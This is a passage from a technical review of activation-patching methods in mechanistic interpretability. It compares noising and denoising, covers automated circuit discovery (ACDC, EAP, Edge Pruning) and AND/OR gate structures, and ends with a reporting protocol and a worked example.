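A set of heads can have the lowest score without being the best set of backups. The researchers removed each set of eight along with the name movers and compared the resulting logit difference with the one left by removing the documented backups. The two values differed by 1.71 for the 0.18 set, 0.99 for the 0.24 set, and 1.24 for random heads. Matching the model's response to one removal is a weak constraint, and heads that merely have large effects can satisfy it.

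Another approach is to remove a circuit and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for circuits that handle whether a noun refers to something alive, and the second search found almost nothing in any of four models. This is decent evidence against a compact backup circuit. According to the paper, the result does not rule out a backup spread over many connections, or one that only a different objective or dataset would reveal.

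Passing these tests also does not show that a circuit is specific to its task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits of heads and MLPs for six tasks in five models and ablated them. With one discovery method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. They zeroed the components, and found the same pattern when they used averages instead, so the result partly reflects the loss of general computation that every task needs. Noising with a matched prompt would leave much of that computation intact, and might show the circuits to be more task-specific.

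### Why corrupting every head does less damage than corrupting the circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran the noising tests on the IOI circuit with matched prompts, treating the 118 other heads as the complement:

| Heads corrupted | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 118 heads outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| The 26 heads of the circuit | 4.75 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Corrupting all the heads does 1.08 less damage (before rounding) than corrupting only the circuit, even though corrupting more heads should do at least as much. The same is true on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so the result is not an artefact of averaging. Shi and colleagues reported a similar result in 2024 for connections instead of heads.

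The cross-component term for the two groups reconciles the numbers:

3.68 ≈ 4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52

The outside heads contribute 1.44 towards the right name when the circuit is intact and 1.08 towards the wrong one when it is corrupted, which gives the 2.52 difference. If the clean score was near the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured, then the model scores the two names about equally when every head is corrupted, and scores "John" higher when only the circuit is corrupted. A likely reason is that the outside heads are still processing a sentence that contains "John" twice, with no S-inhibition heads to steer the model away from it, but nobody has tested this.

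This puzzle affects how to score completeness. Many later papers drop the search over subsets and remove the whole circuit from the model, treating a larger change in the output as a sign of a more complete circuit. On IOI, the 26 heads would score as more complete than all 144. The incompleteness score with K equal to the whole circuit avoids this problem because it compares the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing everything, so the 1.08 counts as a discrepancy.

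The faithfulness gap also differs here, at 1.44 with matched prompts and every position patched, compared with 0.46 in the original study. Whether a circuit passes or fails depends on the intervention used, and Bayat Makou and colleagues build this into their definition of a circuit.

### Three ways to search for a circuit automatically

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. Automatic methods usually work on edges, the connections from one component's output to another's input, and mostly use noising. They search for a small set of edges that passes the noise-the-complement test, meaning that the set preserves the behaviour when every other edge carries its corrupted activation.

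**Greedy search.** Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced an algorithm called ACDC:

1. Start with the whole graph, and visit the components from the output back to the input.
2. At each component, corrupt one incoming edge.
3. Measure how far the model's predictions move from those of the intact model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
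4. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise, restore it and keep it in the circuit.
5. Go on to the next edge.

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had identified. ACDC is slow because every edge needs its own run, and its results depend heavily on the choice of corruption. On two small models with known circuits, it did poorly when it replaced activations with corrupted ones but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

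**Gradient estimates.** Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids the separate runs. It takes the slope of the score with respect to each activation and multiplies it by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations:

estimated N = (clean − corrupted) · slope in the clean run

estimated D = (clean − corrupted) · slope in the corrupted run

One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all edges at once. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest estimates.

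**Learned masks.** Edge Pruning gives each edge a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mix of its clean and corrupted activations. Gradient descent adjusts all the numbers at once to keep the output close to the original while pushing as many edges as possible towards fully corrupted. At the end, each number becomes 0 or 1, so every edge is either kept clean or fully corrupted.

### An OR gate under each method

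Chen and colleagues worked out what each method does with the basic structures, then confirmed it on their toy network. Suppose B works if either A1 or A2 is clean, and the search uses noising.

- ACDC corrupts A1. A2 still works, so the output does not change and A1 stays corrupted. ACDC then corrupts A2. Now both inputs are corrupted and the output breaks, so A2 stays in the circuit.
- EAP estimates both effects in the intact clean run. Each input already has a working substitute there, so both slopes are close to zero and EAP drops both edges.
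- Edge Pruning has to keep one input to preserve the output. The other adds nothing and counts against sparsity, so it goes. The initial mask values decide which one survives.

When several inputs are perfect substitutes, ACDC keeps only the last one it tests, because the edges it has already dropped stay corrupted. The search order therefore decides which input survives. Conmy and colleagues search from later layers to earlier ones and from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones, which favours the earliest layer and the lowest-numbered head. That preference reflects how the software numbers heads, not anything the model does.

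A denoising search instead starts from the corrupted run and permanently makes an edge clean if doing so does not change the output. Edges that would restore the behaviour stay corrupted and form the circuit. This is a search for a circuit that passes the denoise-the-complement test.

| Method | AND, noising | OR, noising | AND, denoising | OR, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Both inputs | One | One | Both inputs |
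| EAP | Both inputs | Neither | Neither | Both inputs |
| Edge Pruning | Both inputs | One | One | Both inputs |

All three methods find both inputs of an additive structure in either direction.

Chen and colleagues derive what the smallest adequate circuit must contain. Faithfulness and completeness both require every additive input. Faithfulness also requires every AND input and one input from each OR, while completeness, measured by the damage from removing the circuit, requires every OR input and one from each AND. When a noising search that also rewards small circuits drops a backup, it is working correctly, because the smallest circuit that passes its test leaves the backup out.

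EAP-IG, a later variant of EAP, averages the slope over several points on the line between the corrupted and clean inputs. In the toy network, an OR gate responds along the first half of that line and an AND gate along the second, so averaging would give every input of either gate a score of about half its full effect. EAP-IG should therefore miss fewer OR inputs, but its scores cannot distinguish them from AND inputs. Chen and colleagues tested only EAP without averaging.

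### Searching in both directions at once

Their remedy is to ask for a circuit that passes both complement tests. It minimises the sum of two distances, for a fixed number of edges:

distance(clean run, clean run with all other edges corrupted) + distance(corrupted run, corrupted run with all other edges clean)

ACDC can test both directions by carrying two runs through the search and dropping an edge only if the sum of the two changes stays below τ. It then keeps both inputs of an OR because of the change in the corrupted run, and both inputs of an AND because of the change in the clean run. For EAP, Chen and colleagues add the two gradient estimates. For Edge Pruning, they found that optimising both distances together could make the gradients interfere, so they learn one mask in each direction and average the two. Using both directions takes roughly twice as much computation as using one,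 but far less than testing combinations of edges.

The method is a clear improvement for single gates, but the claim that it recovers a "logically complete" circuit holds only under an assumption. The analysis takes each gate to connect directly to the output, with no further gate in between. The nested structure (A OR B) AND (E OR F) breaks that assumption, and the combined search loses one of its inputs:

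| Edge tested | Output of the clean run after noising | Output of the corrupted run after denoising | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, unchanged | 0, unchanged | Drop |
| B | 0, changed | 0, unchanged | Keep |
| E | 1, unchanged | 1, changed | Keep |
| F | 1, unchanged | 1, changed | Keep |

Once the search removes A, A stays corrupted in the clean run and clean in the corrupted run, so the other three can be detected. If the search had started with E, it would have dropped E instead. The combined search still does better than noising alone, which keeps only B and F, but its result again depends on search order.

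### Results on three tasks

Chen and colleagues compared noising with the combined search in GPT-2 small, on three tasks:

| Task | Clean prompt | Change in the corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | The second "John" becomes "Alice" |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" | "1517" becomes "1501" |
| Agreement | "Many girls insulted" (answer: "themselves") | "girls" becomes "girl" |

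They tested circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges and kept the sizes equal across search strategies.

**Completeness.** Removing the combined circuits from the model damaged its performance more than removing the noising circuits did, by both KL divergence and accuracy. The gap was largest for EAP, as expected, since EAP finds no OR inputs under noising. The IOI knockouts give reason to doubt this measure, however, and some of the extra damage could come from leaving behind components that push towards the wrong answer. Comparing these results with the damage from removing every edge would help settle this.

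**Variation between runs.** They extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits differed. The combined search gave more consistent circuits in every case. On IOI, the average number of differing edges fell by:

| Circuit size | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 edges | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 edges | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 edges | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

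The pattern across methods fits the explanation well. Edge Pruning and ACDC both keep one arbitrary edge from each OR gate, and they gain the most. Chen and colleagues also interpret the growth down each column as a sign that larger circuits contain more OR gates. This interpretation is less convincing, because larger circuits have more edges on which to differ. As a share of circuit size, the gain for ACDC falls from 3.4% to about 2.5%. The published figures are differences between the two strategies, so they do not show how much variation remains.

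For ACDC and Edge Pruning, the combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits, and the denoising circuits were worse than both. Combining the two directions clearly improved faithfulness only for EAP. The theory explains the lack of improvement in the other two methods, since a circuit needs only one input per OR gate to be faithful and noising already finds one. Because the number of edges was fixed, including redundant ones might even have made the combined circuits less faithful. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that without a gain in faithfulness it is hard to demonstrate that their circuits are better, and they describe their contribution as largely theoretical.

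### How reliable the AND and OR labels are

Having a circuit from each direction also allows a simple way of labelling edges:

- AND: the edge is in the noising circuit only.
- OR: the edge is in the denoising circuit only.
- Additive: the edge is in both.

Chen and colleagues checked the labels on IOI by removing one or two edges into the same component, repeating this 30 times for each component. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR edge did little damage. Removing two additive edges did much more damage than removing one. The AND and additive results support the labels. The OR result is weaker evidence, because an edge gets that label by having little effect under noising.

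The rule also conflicts with what the search methods do. Under noising, ACDC keeps one input of an OR, and under denoising it keeps both. The survivor is in both circuits, so the rule calls it additive:

| True structure | Noising keeps | Denoising keeps | Label of A1 | Label of A2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 AND A2 | A1, A2 | A2 | AND | Additive |
| A1 OR A2 | A2 | A1, A2 | OR | Additive |

Here ACDC tests A1 first. It mislabels one input of each two-input gate, and the search order determines which one. In gates with more inputs, the error affects a smaller share of them, because ACDC mislabels only the last one tested. EAP avoids the problem because it drops both inputs of a gate in the direction that cannot detect them. The published maps of AND and OR edges in the IOI circuit come from ACDC, so some edges on the additive map probably belong to AND or OR gates.

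Edges can also be mislabelled when the circuits differ in size. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, it will include additive edges that the smaller circuit has no room for, and these will look like AND edges. Chen and colleagues therefore make the two circuits about equal in size. They tested this choice on one 100-edge noising circuit for IOI, varying the denoising circuit from 60 to 140 edges. Their measures of mislabelling were acceptable when the sizes were close.

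However, if the noising and denoising circuits are made the same size, the number of edges found only by noising (AND) must equal the number found only by denoising (OR), whatever the model is doing. Suppose a model has 40 AND edges, 10 OR edges and 10 additive ones. The correct noising circuit has 50 edges and the correct denoising circuit has 20, so no common size gives the right labels. Chen and colleagues report that ACDC finds nearly equal numbers of all three types and attribute this to greedy search, but matching the sizes would be enough to explain the similar AND and OR counts.

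Labels also depend on the threshold. In the toy function with a ceiling at 1.3, each input has a D of 1 and an N of 0.3. At a threshold of 0.5, only denoising finds the inputs, so they count as OR under the rule. At 0.2, both directions find them, so they count as additive. D and N describe the inputs better than either label because they don't change with the threshold.

These errors could matter outside interpretability, because other researchers have begun to build on the labels. *CLUE* (2025) uses the combined search for unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model, and *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses it to study how well previously located circuits hold up as training continues. Chen and colleagues suggest that if one task needs an edge and another needs it removed, an OR label shows that removing it is safe. This is true of any one input to an OR gate, but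 not of all of them together. If a researcher removed every edge labelled OR from a single gate after an ACDC search, the gate would still work, because the mislabelled input would remain. The same edit would break the gate after an EAP search, which labels all the inputs correctly.

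## How to run and report both directions

Few papers report D and N for the same components, but several from 2026 ran both directions or paired a restoration experiment with an ablation. Their results are easy to misread, usually because of a detail that a good report would include, such as the score, the replacement value or the sign of an effect.

### When the score widens the gap

AION-1 is a transformer trained on more than 200 million astronomical observations. It can estimate a galaxy's redshift, which indicates distance, from the galaxy's brightness in several bands of light. Adding an image of the galaxy raises R², the share of the variation in true redshifts that the predictions explain, from 0.869 to 0.931.

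In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) looked for where the model uses the image. They replaced the image of each of 13,551 galaxies with another galaxy's and kept the original brightness data. R² fell to −0.127, worse than always predicting the average redshift. They then patched the contribution of one block (a layer's attention and MLP) at a time, in both directions. The last column of the table below is a calculation explained after the table.

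| Block | Share restored by denoising | Share removed by noising | Restoration expected if effects only add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9999 | 0.987 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.539 | 0.036 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.316 | 0.010 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 0.162 | 0.007 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 0.340 | 0.024 | 0.29 |
| 12 | 0.324 | 0.023 | 0.28 |

Block 1 is both sufficient and necessary on these inputs. Denoising each of the eleven later blocks restores between 16% and 54% of the gap, but noising each one removes at most 3.6% of it, which looks strongly OR-like.

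Much of that difference could come from R² itself, because R² squares the errors. Suppose a patch moves every predicted redshift by a fraction p of the distance between its clean and corrupted values, in whichever direction the researcher patches. Noising then adds p² of the extra squared error, and denoising removes 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p² of it. With p = 0.1, noising removes 1% of the gap and denoising restores 19%, although the block shifts the prediction by the same amount both times. (This assumes that the clean run's own errors are unrelated to the shift.)

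The last column uses p from the noising result and accounts for most of the restoration in blocks 5 to 12. Blocks 2 to 4 restore 13 to 20 percentage points more than that column predicts, so their interaction is probably real. Recording how far each predicted redshift moved would test for the interaction directly.

The choice of denominator also affects how large an effect looks. Noising block 2 lowers R² from 0.931 to 0.892. That loss is only 3.6% of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, which is large because a wrong image is so misleading, but it is 62% of what the images add. Denoising any single later block can undo part of the harm from a wrong image, but it recovers none of the benefit of the right one, because R² stays below 0.869, the score without images.

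### When a study pairs restoration with ablation

TabPFN-2.5 predicts a missing column in a table from rows where that column is filled in. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested the model's attention heads on tables where the target was a × b + c. Ablating head 2 had its largest effect at layer 0 (0.076 standard deviations), but restoring its clean output had its largest effect at layer 6 (0.228). For heads 0 and 1, both effects peaked in layers 12 and 13.

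A later peak for restoration makes sense, since a later activation already contains the results of earlier steps. But the six-layer difference could also come from the replacement value, and only noising the same heads would separate the effect of that value from the effect of the experiment's direction.

On a second task, with 50 input columns, the ablation peak for head 2 moved to layer 16. Restoring heads 1 and 2 had its largest effects there at −25.5% and −18.5% of the gap. The negative signs mean that the patches pushed the prediction away from its clean value, so a table of absolute sizes would make these effects look like recoveries. Gupta and colleagues also restored the whole residual stream, recovered about 100% of the gap at every layer, and took this as consistent with a highly distributed representation. But that patch would recover the clean prediction in any network, so it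 is only a check on the code.

Ablation and restoration results differ more sharply in Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*. Their two-layer transformers had to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on the examples in the prompt. Some networks began training with mostly copy-last examples and moved gradually to an even mix. In those networks, mean-ablating the second layer's attention cut copy-first accuracy to 2.06% but left copy-last accuracy at 99.1%.

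The researchers then corrupted copy-last prompts by relabelling the examples with the other rule, and restored parts of the same attention layer. The layer's keys help determine where its heads read, and its values are what the heads extract there.

| Restored in the second attention layer | Copy-last accuracy recovered |
|---|---|
| Keys | 39.0% |
| Values | 19.3% |
| Keys and values | 100% |

The layer can therefore produce the copy-last answer but isn't necessary for it. Bruijns and colleagues explain that the first layer has already written the answer where the second layer's MLP can use it. Their phrase "sufficient to perform copy-last" is slightly too strong because the clean keys and values already contain the first layer's work, so the second layer can deliver the answer but may not be able to compute it alone.

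Patching keys and values together recovers far more than the sum of their separate effects, so patching them only separately would have understated the layer's role. Individual networks also differed widely from the averages, with a standard deviation across training runs of 34.4 percentage points for keys and 21.6 for values.

### When neither prompt is the right one

Some behaviours have no correct answer, so the labels "clean" and "corrupted" are arbitrary. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, gave Pythia-410M strings of 200 letters, all Bs and Cs, with either 50 or 150 Bs. They measured how much the number of Bs changed the logit difference between "various" and "successful". They then patched selected heads in both directions, replacing their outputs with averages from prompts with the other number of Bs. If the 150-B prompts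 are treated as clean, patching their averages into 50-B prompts is denoising, and the reverse is noising.

A match score of 1 means that the patch reproduced the effect of the count exactly. (The low-to-high scores below follow from the published averages of the two directions.)

| Order of the letters | Heads patched | High to low | Low to high | Share of effect removed by ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
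| All Bs first | 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| All Cs first | 12 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Alternating | 3 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Random | About 7 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The two directions agree closely, but this is little evidence about heads in general, because the search chose sets that scored well on the average of both. The match score also penalises overshooting as much as undershooting, so equal scores do not guarantee equal effects. For example, patches with 80% and 120% of the full effect both score 0.8. Li and colleagues report the directions separately because an average can hide a weak result in one of them. They also use the words "necessity" and "sufficiency" only for their own tests.

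### Restoring a head does not show what it carries

A component that passes tests of necessity and restoration may still not carry the information its proposed role suggests. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied heads that Qwen2.5-7B uses for arithmetic with clock times. Ablating the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on clock-time prompts and by at most 0.486 on other kinds of prompt. For the leading head, L0H0, restoring the clean output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the ablation damage.

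Quirke tested whether L0H0 carries the instruction to add or subtract by copying its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 in a control where both prompts called for the same computation. The patch was moving general content from one prompt to the other, not specifically the instruction to add.

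None of the eight heads and head sets that passed the repair test transferred the computation cleanly. The result doesn't prove that no such component exists, because the full test covered about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, most of its results have no confidence intervals, and its positive controls worked only in easier settings. It is still a good reason to write that a head's output "repairs the behaviour on this prompt" rather than that the head "selects addition".

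### Reading D and N together

The table below lists structures compatible with each combination. An effect counts as "high" if it clearly exceeds the effects of randomly chosen components from the same layers and is large enough to matter on the chosen score.

| D | N | Compatible structures | Follow-up that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | A bottleneck; a late stage of a chain; a large additive contribution | Path patching into and out of the component; noising everything outside the proposed circuit |
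| High | Low | One of several substitutes; a component whose loss later layers repair; a component with less opposition in the corrupted run; a score that flattens or squares | Noise it together with possible substitutes; repeat with another score |
| Low | High | One of several required inputs; an early stage whose partner the corrupted prompt also changed | Denoise it together with its possible partner; use a corrupted prompt that changes less |
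| Low | Low | No role; the same activation on both prompts; nested gates; a silent backup; two routes that cancel | Another corrupted prompt; repeat with the main components corrupted; path patching for each route |
| Negative | Negative | A component that works against the behaviour | Check the two logits separately; patch it together with the components that direct it |

When only one effect is negative, the component may play different roles in the two runs, or the patch may have triggered a large response elsewhere in the model. Joint patches can help distinguish these cases.

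Path patching shows whether component A affects the output only through component B, or affects it directly while B takes its input from A and strengthens or weakens the result. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that these two arrangements look identical when a researcher patches whole components, even though only the second has a direct connection from A to the output.

Changing the corrupted prompt shows how far a result generalizes. When Li and colleagues selected sets of eight heads on one ordering of the letters and patched them on another, the match scores ranged from −0.84 to 0.89. Some sets worked almost as well as before, while others did worse than no patch.

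### A reporting protocol

1. **Prompts.** Print an example pair and state which prompt is clean. If the dataset includes both orderings of each pair, report each ordering separately, because averaging them forces mean D and mean N to be equal.
2. **Score.** Define it exactly and use a continuous one, such as the logit difference, for the main results. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest a table with one row per patching experiment and one column per metric.
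3. **Patch.** Name the component and the token positions. For an ablation, give the replacement value.
4. **Four run scores.** Report Y11, Y00, Y01 and Y10 before normalising. Y11 and Y00 are the same for every component, so this adds only two columns to the table.
5. **Effects.** Report D, N and INT with their signs, a confidence interval for each, and the spread across prompt pairs.
6. **Controls.** Repeat the patches with matched random components and with unrelated donor prompts.
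7. **Groups.** Patch any proposed group together, in both directions, and print the joint effect next to the sum of the single effects.

A paired bootstrap gives suitable intervals. Each repetition draws prompt pairs at random with replacement, computes all four average scores from that draw, and recalculates D, N and INT. After about 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the values for each measure form its interval. The four scores share a draw because a prompt that is hard in one run tends to be hard in the others. Zhang and colleagues note that separate draws would overstate the uncertainty of the differences.

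Testing many components produces false positives even with good intervals. If none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had any effect, about seven of the 95% intervals would exclude zero in each patching direction.

The best controls change one property of the patch at a time:

| Control | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random components, matched for number and layer | Whether any patch of this size would have the effect | In Li and colleagues' study, ablating random heads removed 2–7% of the count effect, against 66–92% for the selected heads |
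| A donor prompt with the same rule but unrelated words | Whether the activation carries the rule or the particular words | Wessel (2026), *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* |
| A donor prompt that asks for the same computation as the target | Whether the patch moves the computation or general content | In Quirke's study, 1.338 for this control against 1.209 for the real test |
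| The prompt's own activation | Whether the patching code works | The score should not change |

Wessel's task was to continue three-word patterns such as ABA. Patching heads from a ten-example prompt into a one-example prompt raised Gemma 2-2B's accuracy from 17% to 88%. In Llama 3.1-8B, patching the heads that apply the rule gave 83% accuracy whether the donor prompt was matched or had entirely different words. In Gemma, the donor with different words had only 69% of the matched donor's effect, so these heads seem to carry something specific to the words as well as the rule. An experiment with only matched donors would not have shown this difference between the models.

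### If only one direction is possible

The right direction depends on the question:

| Question | Direction | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| What does the behaviour depend on in the intact model? | Noising | Components with substitutes |
| Which activations already contain enough to change the answer? | Denoising | Inputs that need a partner |
| Which early stages feed a known late component? | Noising | Stages with a backup |
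| Which components can do the same job? | Denoising | Backups that stay silent on the clean prompt |
| Does a proposed circuit preserve the behaviour? | Noising everything outside it | Substitutes outside the circuit |

When compute is limited, it is better to patch whole layers in both directions than to patch individual heads in only one. Patching each of GPT-2 small's 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs in both directions takes 48 patched runs per prompt pair, a third of the 144 needed to patch every head in one direction. A researcher can then patch smaller parts of the layers where either effect is large, although heads with opposite effects in the same layer may cancel out and be missed.

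Running one direction on every component and the other only on the top results is a worse way to save compute. It skips the components that score near zero on the first test, which are the ones that most need the second.

### Wording the conclusion

*HydraHead* (2026) describes a component as dispensable if noising it barely changes the score. By that rule, both inputs of an OR are dispensable. More careful sentences give the direction, the size of the effect and the prompts:

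| Result | Sentence to write | Overclaim it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| High D, high N | "On these galaxies, restoring block 1 recovered over 99.9% of the gap in R², and corrupting it removed 98.7%." | "Block 1 computes redshift." |
| High D, low N | "L9H9's clean output raised the logit difference by 2.58 in the corrupted run, but corrupting it in the clean run cost only 0.29." | "L9H9 is the most important head", or "L9H9 is dispensable." |
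| Low D, high N | "The clean run depends on L5H5, but restoring L5H5 alone has little effect when all three names differ." | "L5H5 stores the answer", or "L5H5 plays no part." |
| Low D, low N | "Neither patch changed the score by more than 0.05 with this pair of prompts." | "This head is irrelevant to the task." |
| Large joint effect, small single effects | "Corrupting either head had little effect, but corrupting both removed most of the preference." | "Neither head matters", or "These two heads are *the* circuit." |

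Joshi and colleagues recommend a similar limit on claims about refusal, the behaviour of declining harmful requests. A successful patch at a layer supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the layer is the refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new attacks.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher tests three heads on 200 IOI sentences, each paired with a sentence that uses three other names. The average logit difference is 3.60 in the clean run and 0.10 in the corrupted run, a gap of 3.50. The numbers in this example are invented, and the brackets give 95% intervals.

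| Head | Y01 | Y10 | D = Y01 − 0.10 | N = 3.60 − Y10 | INT = N − D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.10 | 3.30 | 2.00 [1.85, 2.15] | 0.30 [0.20, 0.40] | −1.70 [−1.88, −1.52] |
| B | 1.70 | 3.40 | 1.60 [1.46, 1.74] | 0.20 [0.11, 0.29] | −1.40 [−1.57, −1.23] |
| C | 0.15 | 2.40 | 0.05 [−0.02, 0.12] | 1.20 [1.08, 1.32] | +1.15 [1.01, 1.29] |
| Random heads, same layers | 0.12 | 3.57 | 0.02 | 0.03 | +0.01 |

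A and B have high D and low N, so they may be substitutes. C has low D and high N, so it may need something that the corrupted prompt lacks. The average for A also hides some variation, because noising it *raised* the score on 68 of the 200 pairs. Three follow-ups test these readings:

| Follow-up | Effect | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Noise A and B together | Score falls by 2.10 | The single effects sum to 0.50 |
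| Denoise A with its output from a sentence about Sarah and Tom | Score rises by 0.04 | 2.00 with the matched sentence |
| Denoise C when the corrupted prompt keeps "Mary" and "John" and changes only the last name | Score rises by 1.10, out of a gap of 3.40 | 0.05 with three new names |

The joint loss is 1.60 more than the sum of the single losses, so each head makes up for much of the other's absence. The unrelated donor shows that A's output is specific to the names in its sentence. C has a large effect once the corrupted prompt contains the names it helps the model choose between. The researcher could write:

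> On 200 IOI sentences paired with sentences about other people, restoring head A alone recovered 57% of the lost logit difference, and restoring head B alone recovered 46%. Corrupting either one in the clean run removed less than 10%, but corrupting both removed 60%. Much of the preference for the right name therefore depends on having at least one of them. Corrupting head C removed 34%. Restoring C recovered 1% when the corrupted prompt used three new names and 32% when it kept the original two, so the effect of restoring C depends on those names being present. We tested only one sentence template and did not test groups of three or more heads.
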